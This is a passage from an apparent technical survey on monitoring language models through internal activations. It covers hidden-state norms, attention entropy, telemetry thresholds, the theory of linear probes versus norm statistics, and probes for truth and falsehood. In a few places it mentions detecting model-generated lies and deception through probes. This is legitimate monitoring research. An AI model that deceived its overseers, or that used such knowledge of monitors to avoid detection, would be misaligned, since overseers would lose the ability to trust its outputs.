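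By Pythagoras' theorem, if the directions have length one and are nearly at right angles, the squared norm is roughly the sum of the squared strengths. So if reasoning adds a component at right angles to everything else, the vector gets longer. In the late layers of the models Zhang and colleagues checked, the reasoning component had a length of about 117 and the rest of the vector about 186, with a cosine of 0.057 between the two. The combined vector was about 225 long, or 21% longer than without the reasoning component.

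However, a large norm doesn't establish that reasoning features are present, because any other component at right angles would also lengthen the vector. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to their reasoning features.

In four models, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the strength of the reasoning features. But the calculation pooled all layers, and both quantities rise steeply in the last quarter of the network, so depth alone would produce some correlation. The norm also correlated with the entropy of the final output, at 0.52 to 0.67. Depth is less likely to explain this result, because the calculation used only the last quarter of the layers. In a late layer of one model, the tokens with high norms were mostly connectives such as "if", "then" and "but".

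Zhang and colleagues also tested whether high-norm states matter to the answer. In the last quarter of the layers, they shrank some of these states to a tenth of their length, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from shrinking the same share of randomly chosen states. When they shrank 1% of states in Qwen3-14B, accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 58.8% to 11.4% for high-norm states and to 46.8% for random ones. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the same test lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 47.6% for high-norm states and to 48.6% for random ones.

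High-norm states therefore seem to matter a great deal in some models, but not only for reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, which the paper classes as a knowledge test, shrinking them lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.6% to 50.9%, while random shrinking lowered it to 60.2%.

The paper then uses the norm to improve answers, for example by generating several candidates and keeping the one with the largest total norm. Its three techniques raised accuracy by an average of 4.51% in relative terms, and by 9.13% on hard reasoning tasks. The total norm is a sum over tokens, so longer answers tend to score higher, and some of the benefit from choosing between candidates could come from length.

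Sparsity is another way to summarise a single hidden state. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* computes the fraction of coordinates within 0.01 of zero:

$$S = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|h_r| < 0.01\,\big]$$

A high value means relatively few coordinates account for most of the activity. The fixed cut-off makes layers hard to compare, because a coordinate of 0.01 is a larger part of a short vector than of a long one.

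### The spread of several hidden states

Other statistics measure how widely a set of hidden states spreads out. Let $H$ be the matrix whose $m$ rows are the hidden states of the tokens in a text, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of $HH^{\top}$, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. Two common statistics are

$$\text{hidden score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \lambda_i \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log q_i, \quad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

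The hidden score is a log-volume. Two tokens with hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3) form a square with an area of 9, so their hidden score is log 9, or 2.20. The states (3, 0) and (3, 1) point in nearly the same direction and form a parallelogram with an area of 3, so their score is log 3, or 1.10. The matrix entropies of the two pairs are 0.69 and 0.12, respectively.

Doubling every hidden state would raise the hidden score by 1.39 and leave the matrix entropy unchanged. The hidden score therefore depends on the size of the hidden states as well as their spread. *D-Score* (2026) avoids this dependence on size by using only ratios between the singular values of $H$, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues. It treats a more even spread as a sign of hallucination.

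EigenScore, introduced in *INSIDE* (2024), applies the log-volume idea to several answers instead of several tokens. The model answers the same question repeatedly, and the score is the average log eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the answers' internal states. If the answers differ in meaning, their states spread out and the score rises. EigenScore requires several generations per question, while the hidden score needs only one forward pass.

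### Attention statistics

For attention weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ over $n$ tokens, the attention entropy is

$$H_a = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log a_j$$

The term "attention entropy" is used for two calculations that average over a model's attention heads at different steps. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* averages the heads' weights and then computes the entropy, while *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* computes each head's entropy and then averages. If one head puts all its attention on one token and a second head puts all its attention on another, the first method gives 0.69 and the second gives 0.

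Attention entropy also depends on text length. Its maximum over $n$ tokens is $\log n$, which is 2.3 for 10 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000, so a long text can have higher entropy than a short one just because there are more tokens to attend to.

Attention mass is the total attention weight on a chosen set of tokens. It can be measured on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to build a hallucination detector, SinkProbe. With Llama-3.2-3B, SinkProbe had an AUROC of 0.845 on GSM8K and 0.758 on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. These scores were slightly higher than those of the other attention-based detectors in the comparison.

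Such a detector may not work on another model, because some recent designs have largely removed attention sinks. *ValueDiff* (2026) measured a sink rate of 0.80 in Llama 3.1-8B and 0.01 in Qwen3.5-9B.

A narrower statistic measures how much each token attends to itself. If $A_{jj}$ is the weight that token $j$ puts on itself, the attention score is the average of $\log A_{jj}$ over all tokens and heads.

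### Change across layers and tokens

Any of these measurements can become a series. Ali and colleagues do this for entropy across layers. They apply the model's final matrix to the hidden state at each layer, which gives the next-token distribution the model would have if it stopped there. They then compute the entropy of each distribution and the change from the layer before:

$$\Delta H_\ell = H_\ell - H_{\ell-1}$$

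A rise in entropy from one layer to the next suggests that the model has more candidates for the next token, and a fall suggests that it has pruned some. The candidates are the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds 0.6. For example, if the distribution changes from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) at one layer to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) at the next, the entropy falls by 0.28 nats and the number of candidates falls from two to one. In four models, changes in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the number of candidates, so this interpretation is reasonable.

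Across 12 models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters, the resulting entropy profiles clustered by model family more than by size. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a high plateau for many layers and fell at the end. A rule such as "high entropy in the middle layers is a bad sign" would therefore mean different things in different families.

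Measurements taken at each token are also hard to compare across answers because answers differ in length. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* samples 101 evenly spaced positions from each answer, then compares the average and variability of attention entropy and sparsity between correct and incorrect answers.

An average and a variance ignore order. The entropies 0.2, 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 have the same average and variance as 0.2, 1.2, 0.2, 1.2, although one model became unsure and stayed unsure while the other kept alternating. Autocorrelation distinguishes them by comparing each value with the one $k$ steps later:

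$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-k} (x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t+k} - \bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - \bar{x})^2}$$

With $k = 1$, the statistic is 0.25 for the lasting change and −0.75 for the alternating series. It is an obvious candidate for telemetry, but published detectors don't seem to use it.

Summary statistics can also be computed from the key-value cache, where a model stores two vectors for every earlier token at each layer. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets, and the value carries its content. *ValueDiff* measures how much keys and values vary in their distance from their average. *DistillCache* (2026) records five numbers per stored token, including the attention it receives and the norm of its value vector. Someone could track these numbers while a model writes, but both papers use them to decide which tokens to delete when memory is short.

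Cache statistics can't reveal anything absent from the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out that keys and values are fixed projections of it, and shows that a model writes identical tokens after its cache is deleted and recomputed. But the residual stream here means the hidden states of all earlier tokens together, so a probe that reads one position could still miss something that a statistic of the whole cache picks up.

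### Named concepts as coordinates

Chen's Lingtai, which lies between probes and telemetry, takes its named concepts from text in the domain it monitors. For computer code, software extracts frequent terms from public Python programs and combines terms that occur together into titles such as "parser args add_argument". The model reads each title, and its hidden state at the last token becomes an anchor, $c_i$. When the model later writes code, each hidden state $h$ gets a similarity to every anchor:

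$$k_i = \exp\big(-(2 - 2\cos(h, c_i))\big)$$

A hidden state that points in the same direction as an anchor has a similarity of 1, and one at right angles to it has a similarity of 0.14. The main statistic is the variance of these similarities across the 161 anchors.

On 50 programming problems, this variance had a rank correlation of 0.297 with output entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Random anchors gave 0.011, so the choice of anchors mattered. But the plain variance of the hidden state's 3,584 coordinates, which doesn't use concepts, tracked uncertainty better, with a correlation of 0.384.

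The anchors' names might still make the telemetry easier to interpret, but on another set of programming problems, the effective number of active anchors was about 160 out of 161. Almost every concept was active on almost every token, so the names did little to identify what the model was working on.

Entropy rose steadily with the variance on one set of programming problems, but on another it was highest when the variance was either very low or very high.

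Chen tested whether Lingtai could detect wrong code before the model wrote it, comparing failing and passing programs at matched positions. The AUROC was 0.62 at the end of the prompt and 0.49 at the point where failing programs first departed from the reference solution. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.64. An earlier analysis had suggested that Lingtai could detect wrong code in advance, but it compared failing and passing programs at different positions. Lingtai does have low overhead, adding only 0.7% to 1.6% to the time per token.

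### From measurements to a verdict

A 200-token answer has 200 entropies, one per token, but a user wants a single verdict on the answer. The usual first step is to combine the values in a window, which may be the whole answer or just its beginning. For example, if five tokens have entropies of 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 1.08 and 0.30, their average is 0.50 and their maximum is 1.08. A threshold of 1.0 would flag this answer if applied to the maximum but not to the average.

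Some thresholds need no labels. A user who can check only 10% of answers can choose the 10% with the highest entropy. Zhang and colleagues compare each token with others in the same answer. They flag a token if its norm exceeds the upper quartile by at least one and a half times the gap between the lower and upper quartiles. If the quartiles are 200 and 220, the threshold is 250. They chose a relative rule because norms differ so much between benchmarks that a high value on grade-school mathematics could be a low one on GPQA.

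Other thresholds need a few labels. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses a labelled validation set to choose the best threshold for each layer and the best layer overall. Fitting one or two numbers takes far less data than fitting the thousands of weights in a linear probe. Even when a threshold is set without labels, some labels are useful for checking which side of it the errors are on.

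*EEG for LLMs* tested how useful telemetry is in practice. It ran three models on three kinds of task with three random seeds each, for a total of 27 runs, and recorded uncertainty, surprisal, shifts in the output distribution and a few layer summaries. The patterns varied strongly between models and tasks. The paper then used telemetry to decide whether to accept an 8-billion-parameter model's answer, try again or pass the question to a 32-billion-parameter model.

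On GSM8K, passing questions to a larger model improved accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points at 1.42 times the estimated cost. On TriviaQA, the gain was 1.5 points at 2.81 times the cost. The larger model may well be better at these questions anyway, so telemetry would account only for the gain over passing it the same number of questions at random.

With more labels, a classifier can combine many measurements. If $f$ is the fixed list of measurements, computed from a forward pass $x$, the score is

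$$s = v \cdot f(x) + c$$

where training determines the weights $v$ and the constant $c$. This has the same form as a linear probe and takes the same kind of training. It is a probe on compressed features, so the real contrast between the two methods is which features the classifier may use, and not whether training is involved. (The measurements in $f$ may be nonlinear, like the norm, or come from many tokens and layers, so a telemetry classifier isn't simply a linear probe with fewer weights.)

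Training a classifier on attention data can improve hallucination detection over averaging across heads. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) compares the attention score, which averages over all heads, with a classifier that receives a separate value for each head and can learn which heads matter. Both methods start from how much tokens attend to themselves. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* made the same comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, and the classifier had a higher AUROC than the average on both TriviaQA (0.789 versus 0.672) and GSM8K (0.819 versus 0.743).

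### What geometric statistics respond to

A statistic that detects wrong answers may also respond to other things. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested this for the hidden score, matrix entropy and attention score. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read templated answers, such as "The answer to 'What is 4 x 3?' is 12", to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and word counts.

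They then damaged the answers in five ways. Examples from a talk by Yeats and colleagues include a wrong number, an added "maybe", an answer to a different question, two contradictory answers in a row and a sentence that stops before the number. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each error, with all three subjects mixed:

| Error | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
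|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Expressed doubt | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant answer | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut-off answer | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three statistics were worse at detecting a wrong number than at detecting an irrelevant answer. Each figure is the best over all layers, so it somewhat overstates performance.

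Contradictory answers almost always got better hidden and attention scores than correct ones. Length could explain much of this. The contradictory answers are longer because they repeat the sentence, while the cut-off answers are shorter. Matrix entropy can rise with length because there are more eigenvalues to spread over, and the attention score tends to fall because each token has more earlier tokens to attend to. The table fits this pattern. Matrix entropy is high for the long answers and low for the short ones, and the other two statistics show the reverse.

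Subject matter had a large effect too. The hidden score detected the most severe wrong numbers with an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting. The attention score reached 0.75 on history. When the subjects were mixed, the AUROC fell to 0.57 for the hidden score and 0.60 for the attention score. This happened because each score's typical values differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a single threshold would mostly have separated multiplication from history.

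This sensitivity may help explain why papers disagree about what high scores indicate. Yeats and colleagues associate high hidden and attention scores with hallucination. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, which studies long chains of reasoning, treats high values of closely related scores as signs of reliability.

Yeats and colleagues' remedy is to compare each answer with altered versions of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, compute the statistic for each version, and measure how far the original lies from their average:

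$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the altered versions. All versions have the same subject and wording, and nearly always the same length, so the effects of these factors largely cancel. For the smallest errors with all subjects mixed, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

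The method needs six more forward passes per answer and a way to locate the part of the answer to alter. Altering a number is easy, but for a free-text answer, someone would first have to decide which alternatives are close enough to compare.

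## What each readout can and cannot detect in principle

How well a probe or summary statistic detects an internal state depends on how that state changes the activations. Suppose that for right answers, a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong answers, the hidden state is generated the same way, with one change. Real hidden states don't look like this, but this idealised model lets us calculate every AUROC by hand.

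The calculations all use one formula. If a detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with means $m_0$ and $m_1$ and standard deviations $s_0$ and $s_1$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2 + s_1^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

### A shift along one direction

First, suppose wrong answers shift the hidden state by 3 units along a unit vector $u$, so $h = z + 3u$, where $z$ is the noise. The ideal linear probe uses $w = u$. Its scores average 0 for right answers and 3 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, so the AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(2.12) = 0.98$.

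The squared norm does much worse. For right answers it is a sum of 4,096 squared draws, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8192} \approx 90.5$. The shift raises the mean by only $3^2 = 9$ and the variance from 8,192 to 8,228. The AUROC is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{8192 + 8228}}\right) = \Phi(0.07) = 0.53$$

The shift would have to be about 17 units long, instead of 3, for the squared norm to match the probe.

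### A change of scale

Now suppose wrong answers multiply every coordinate by 1.05 instead, so $h = 1.05z$. Whatever weights a linear probe uses, its scores are symmetric around the same point for right and wrong answers. A random wrong answer therefore scores above a random right one exactly half the time, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

The squared norm goes up by a factor of $1.05^2 = 1.1025$. Its mean rises from 4,096 to about 4,516 and its standard deviation from 90.5 to 99.8, so

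$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{419.8}{\sqrt{8192 + 9957}}\right) = \Phi(3.12) = 0.999$$

The change is tiny in any one coordinate, but the squared norm adds up the evidence from all 4,096.

Aoshima and Yata (2015), in *High-dimensional quadratic classifiers in non-sparse settings*, simulated a similar case with correlated coordinates. The two classes had the same mean, but one had 1.5 times the variance of the other. They estimated the class means from 5 and 10 examples and tried up to 4,096 dimensions. The linear rule's error rate stayed close to 0.5, while three rules that also used the classes' known variances did well as the number of dimensions grew.

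No detector can beat the linear probe at detecting the shift in mean, or the squared norm at detecting the change in scale. For two Gaussian classes, the best rule compares a hidden state's squared distance from each class mean, adjusted for that class's covariance. If the covariances are equal, the squared terms cancel and leave a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, which is what a linear probe computes. If both means are zero and only the scale differs, the rule depends only on the squared norm.

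### The cost of learning a direction

The ideal probe had the right direction from the start, whereas a real one has to estimate it. Suppose we estimate it with the difference of means, using $n$ right answers and $n$ wrong ones. Each average has noise with variance $1/n$ in every coordinate, so the difference has noise with variance $2/n$. The estimated direction is

$$\hat{w} = 3u + \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 \approx 4096 \times \frac{2}{n} = \frac{8192}{n}$$

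On new answers, the average scores of the two classes differ by about $\hat{w} \cdot 3u \approx 9$. The standard deviation of the scores within each class is the length of $\hat{w}$, which is about $\sqrt{9 + 8192/n}$. This gives

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{9 + 8192/n}}\right)$$

| Labels per class | Squared length of the noise | Standard deviation of scores | AUROC |
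|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 819.2 | 28.8 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 81.9 | 9.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.98 |

With 100 labels per class, the noise in the estimated direction is about 9 units long, three times the length of the signal. The probe still easily beats the squared norm. Even a probe trained on one example of each class would match the squared norm's AUROC of about 0.53.

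The calculation uses the same quantities as *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule* (Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues, 2014), which derives the limiting error rate of difference-of-means rules when the number of dimensions grows along with the number of examples. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) shows that noise in the estimated class means can reduce a classifier that uses every feature to guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. It proposes selecting a subset of the features instead.

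### Information a probe can't use

A summary statistic of a hidden state can't contain information that the hidden state lacks. If $Y$ is the label, $h$ the hidden state and $f(h)$ any statistic computed from it, the data-processing inequality says that

$$I(Y; h) \geq I(Y; f(h))$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. So how can the squared norm succeed where every linear probe fails? Mutual information assumes a reader who can do any computation, and a linear probe can only take a weighted sum.

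Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed readers, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ is the lowest average log loss that any reader in the family can achieve when it receives $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $h$. In their example, decrypting a message adds no information but makes the existing information usable to someone who can't break the code.

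The change of scale gives logistic regression exactly zero usable information. Flipping the sign of every coordinate leaves both classes unchanged, so the weights $w$ and $-w$ have the same loss. The loss is convex, so setting all the weights to zero does at least as well as either. But if the classifier receives the squared norm instead of the hidden state, it can classify almost 99% of answers correctly with one weight and a threshold.

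Alain and Bengio's point that a network's layers can't add information about the input also follows from the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply the inequality to language models and conclude that research on probes needs a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract. When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

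### Statistics of several tokens

A probe that reads one hidden state can also miss what attention entropy, autocorrelation and other statistics of several tokens pick up.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. In right answers their hidden states are independent noise, and in wrong answers the second is an exact copy of the first. Each hidden state has the same distribution either way, so no probe, linear or not, can tell right from wrong by reading only one. Averaging a linear probe's scores over the two tokens still gives an AUROC of 0.5. But the dot product of the two states is about 0 ± 64 for right answers and 4,096 ± 90 for wrong ones, which separates them almost perfectly.

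In a real transformer, the hidden state at a later token depends on the earlier tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard assumptions, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. In principle, someone could therefore recover the prompt from the last hidden state, rerun the model and compute any attention statistic, but a linear probe can't do this. Their recovery algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work.

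### Labels against named content

Telemetry needs fewer labeled examples than a probe because its formula is fixed. For the change of scale, comparing one right answer with one wrong answer would correctly identify which class has the higher norm 99.9% of the time, though setting a good threshold would take more examples.

The norm doesn't show what lengthened the vector, the same drawback that arose with Zhang and colleagues' reasoning features. If deception and uncertainty each shift the hidden state by 3 units in perpendicular directions, both add 9 to the squared norm, so the norm can't distinguish them however many labels are available. A probe trained on deception would score uncertain answers no higher than ordinary ones.

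A classifier trained on a list of telemetry measurements is a compromise between the two methods. If 100 measurements preserved the whole 3-unit shift and had the same kind of noise, the 8,192 in the formula would become 200, and 100 labels per class would give an AUROC of 0.97 instead of 0.75. But whoever chose the measurements would have to preserve the shift without knowing where it was.

### Where real activations differ

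The sharp contrast between the two readouts depends partly on the assumption that hidden states have a mean of zero. Suppose the mean for right answers is instead 60 units long, about the same length as the noise. Scaling the hidden states by 1.05 then also moves the mean by 3 units, and a linear probe can detect the change with an AUROC of 0.98. A 3-unit shift in the direction of the mean raises the squared norm by 369, compared with 9 when the mean is zero, and the norm's AUROC rises from 0.53 to 0.96. With real activations, a probe may therefore be detecting a change in size, and a norm may be detecting a shift along a particular direction.

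Real coordinates also have unequal variances and are correlated with one another. The participation ratio measures how many directions the variance is effectively spread over:

$$PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance. As *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains, it equals the full width if every direction has the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured ratios of 113, 23 and 31 at the final layer of three Pythia and Qwen models. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that just 30 directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation in six models, after scaling all hidden states to the same length.

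This concentration makes the squared norm a less reliable detector, because fewer directions average out less noise. The standard deviation of the squared norm, as a fraction of its mean, is $\sqrt{2/PR}$, which is 2.2% in the idealised model and 13% with a participation ratio of 113. The AUROC for the 1.05 scaling would fall from 0.999 to about 0.70, and to about 0.6 with the two lower ratios. Dividing the component along each direction by its standard deviation before taking the norm would reverse this loss. This needs no labels, but it needs enough data to estimate the variances.

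The difference of means also becomes less accurate, because its noise is largest in the directions with the most variance. With a ratio of 113, the same average variance and an unchanged variance along $u$, the AUROC with 10,000 labels per class would fall from 0.98 to about 0.85. This may be part of why Sadeghi and Becker's covariance correction helped so much. But the correction doesn't always help. In two of Aoshima and Yata's simulations, where the classes had equal covariances and at most 12 and 24 examples, the rule with the full correction did worst, even though it used the true covariance.

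A few very large coordinates can account for most of the norm. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a common definition of these "massive activations" as those with a magnitude over 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. If one coordinate is 100 and the other 4,095 are 0.1, the large one accounts for 99.6% of the squared norm. Raising all the others by 5% would increase the squared norm by only 0.04%.

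Massive activations occur at particular tokens and in very few fixed coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in two coordinates of LLaMA2-7B, at tokens such as the first. Their values barely depend on the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's whole hidden state stays nearly the same across inputs and through the middle layers, so its norm carries little information about the answer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the onset to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network, so a sudden jump in the norm can depend on one number. Anyone averaging norms over an answer should check whether a few such tokens determine the result.

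Dominant directions can also make an arbitrary probe look good. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (*Confidently Deceptive*, 2026) trained probes on activations from two models while the models judged whether responses were deceptive. They also scored 100 random directions for comparison. The top 5% of these had AUROCs of at least 0.75 to 0.87, depending on the model and setup. In the idealised model, that threshold would be about 0.53, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the shift. When they averaged activations over whole generated responses, a few components dominated, and the largest tracked response length.

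Tokens in the same text aren't independent examples. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a feature's signal persists after the token that activated it, and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

When the noise in tokens from the same answer is correlated, labelled tokens provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose each class has 10,000 labelled tokens, from 100 answers of 100 tokens each, and the noise in any two tokens of an answer has a correlation of 0.2. For estimating the class average, these tokens are equivalent to about 480 independent ones, and the AUROC of the learned direction would be 0.89, compared with 0.98 if all 10,000 were independent. Lubana and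 colleagues also found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows steadily through a text. A threshold set on early tokens may therefore be wrong for later ones, even if the model's state is the same.

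## What probes have recovered about truth, knowledge and uncertainty

Papers on probing often sum up their results by writing that a model "knows" something. The word can stand for at least four different labels. Take the earlier example of a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia:

| Label | What the label describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | A sentence, whoever wrote it | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true |
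| The answer is correct | Text that the model has written | "Sydney" is incorrect |
| The model will answer correctly | A question and a model, before any answer exists | It won't |
| The question is answerable | A question | It is answerable |

Only the middle two of the four labels depend on which model reads the text, because a question that one model gets wrong may be easy for another.

### True and false statements

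In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained an influential truth classifier called SAPLMA. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers, which makes it a nonlinear probe. Azaria and Mitchell tried activations from five layers of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, training on statements about five topics and testing on a sixth. The classifier was accurate, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that such probes might detect something that only correlates with truth in the training data.

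Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction separating true from false statements may instead track another feature, such as the probability of the text or how closely the things it mentions are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are just as closely associated in a sentence containing "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and their negations separated along another, roughly at right angles to the first. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of comparison separated in the same direction, which Marks and Tegmark read as evidence that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

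Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a simple model of why the probes fail on negations. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a statement as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state for the statement's topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while $t_P$ reverses when the statement is negated.

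Among affirmative statements, the averages for true and false differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-of-means probe trained only on these uses the direction $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements, the averages differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. The probe therefore sees a gap of

$$2(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right)$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ have the same length, the gap is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$, which explains why Marks and Tegmark's mixed training data helped.

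The measurements fit this model well. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on a mix of affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of training, $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues then built a detector from these directions. They trained it only on simple statements, but it was 94% accurate both on factual statements and on lies that the model itself produced in more realistic scenarios. Logistic regression did about as well on new topics but worse on new types of statement and on the lies. A similar pair of directions appeared in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models.

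### Statements that are neither

A probe with two labels has to call every statement true or false, even when the model has no information either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. They built three datasets, on cities, medicines and word definitions, each with true, false and "neither" statements. They then ran the statements through 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

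Two-label probes, including the difference of means and Bürger and colleagues' detector, often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even after the researchers added a procedure that let these probes output "neither".

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also question the common assumptions that the last token carries the signal and that labels based on the real world match what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for treating the statement as false.

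Their own probe, sAwMIL, reads every token and labels a statement true, false or neither. Training starts with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes. It receives all of a statement's hidden states as a set with a single label. The method then selects the highest-scoring tokens, but only from the part that settles whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A second support vector machine trains on those tokens. Repeating this for each label gives three directions, each separating one label from the other two. A softmax combines the three scores into probabilities.

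The last step, conformal prediction, turns the scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with two labels means the probe is unsure. But the guarantee applies to the dataset's labels, such as "false" for the Bissau statement, so it doesn't establish what the model itself has learned.

sAwMIL classified statements much better than the two-label probes and kept more of its performance on datasets it hadn't trained on. An ordinary support vector machine with three labels did about as well on the last token, though it generalised less well and got worse when it had to read every token. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the third label. The comparison also favours the three-label probes, since they had trained on invented names and the others hadn't.

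The steering results were closer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added each direction to the hidden state just before the end of a statement and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' direction and 0.155 for the difference of means. In Marks and Tegmark's tests, the difference of means had steered better than logistic regression.

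Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, and concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. But directions that aren't opposites can arise even if truth lies on a single axis. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for truth and another for whether the names are familiar, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and statements about invented names at (0, −1). With equal numbers of each, the difference of means is (1.5, 1) for "true against the rest" and (−1.5, 1) for "false against the rest". The cosine between them is −0.38, while exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

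In that case, the "neither" probe would be detecting unfamiliar names. This is still useful for spotting gaps in a model's knowledge, but it may not work when the model cannot answer a question about a famous person. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need validating against more natural examples.

### The right option and the chosen one

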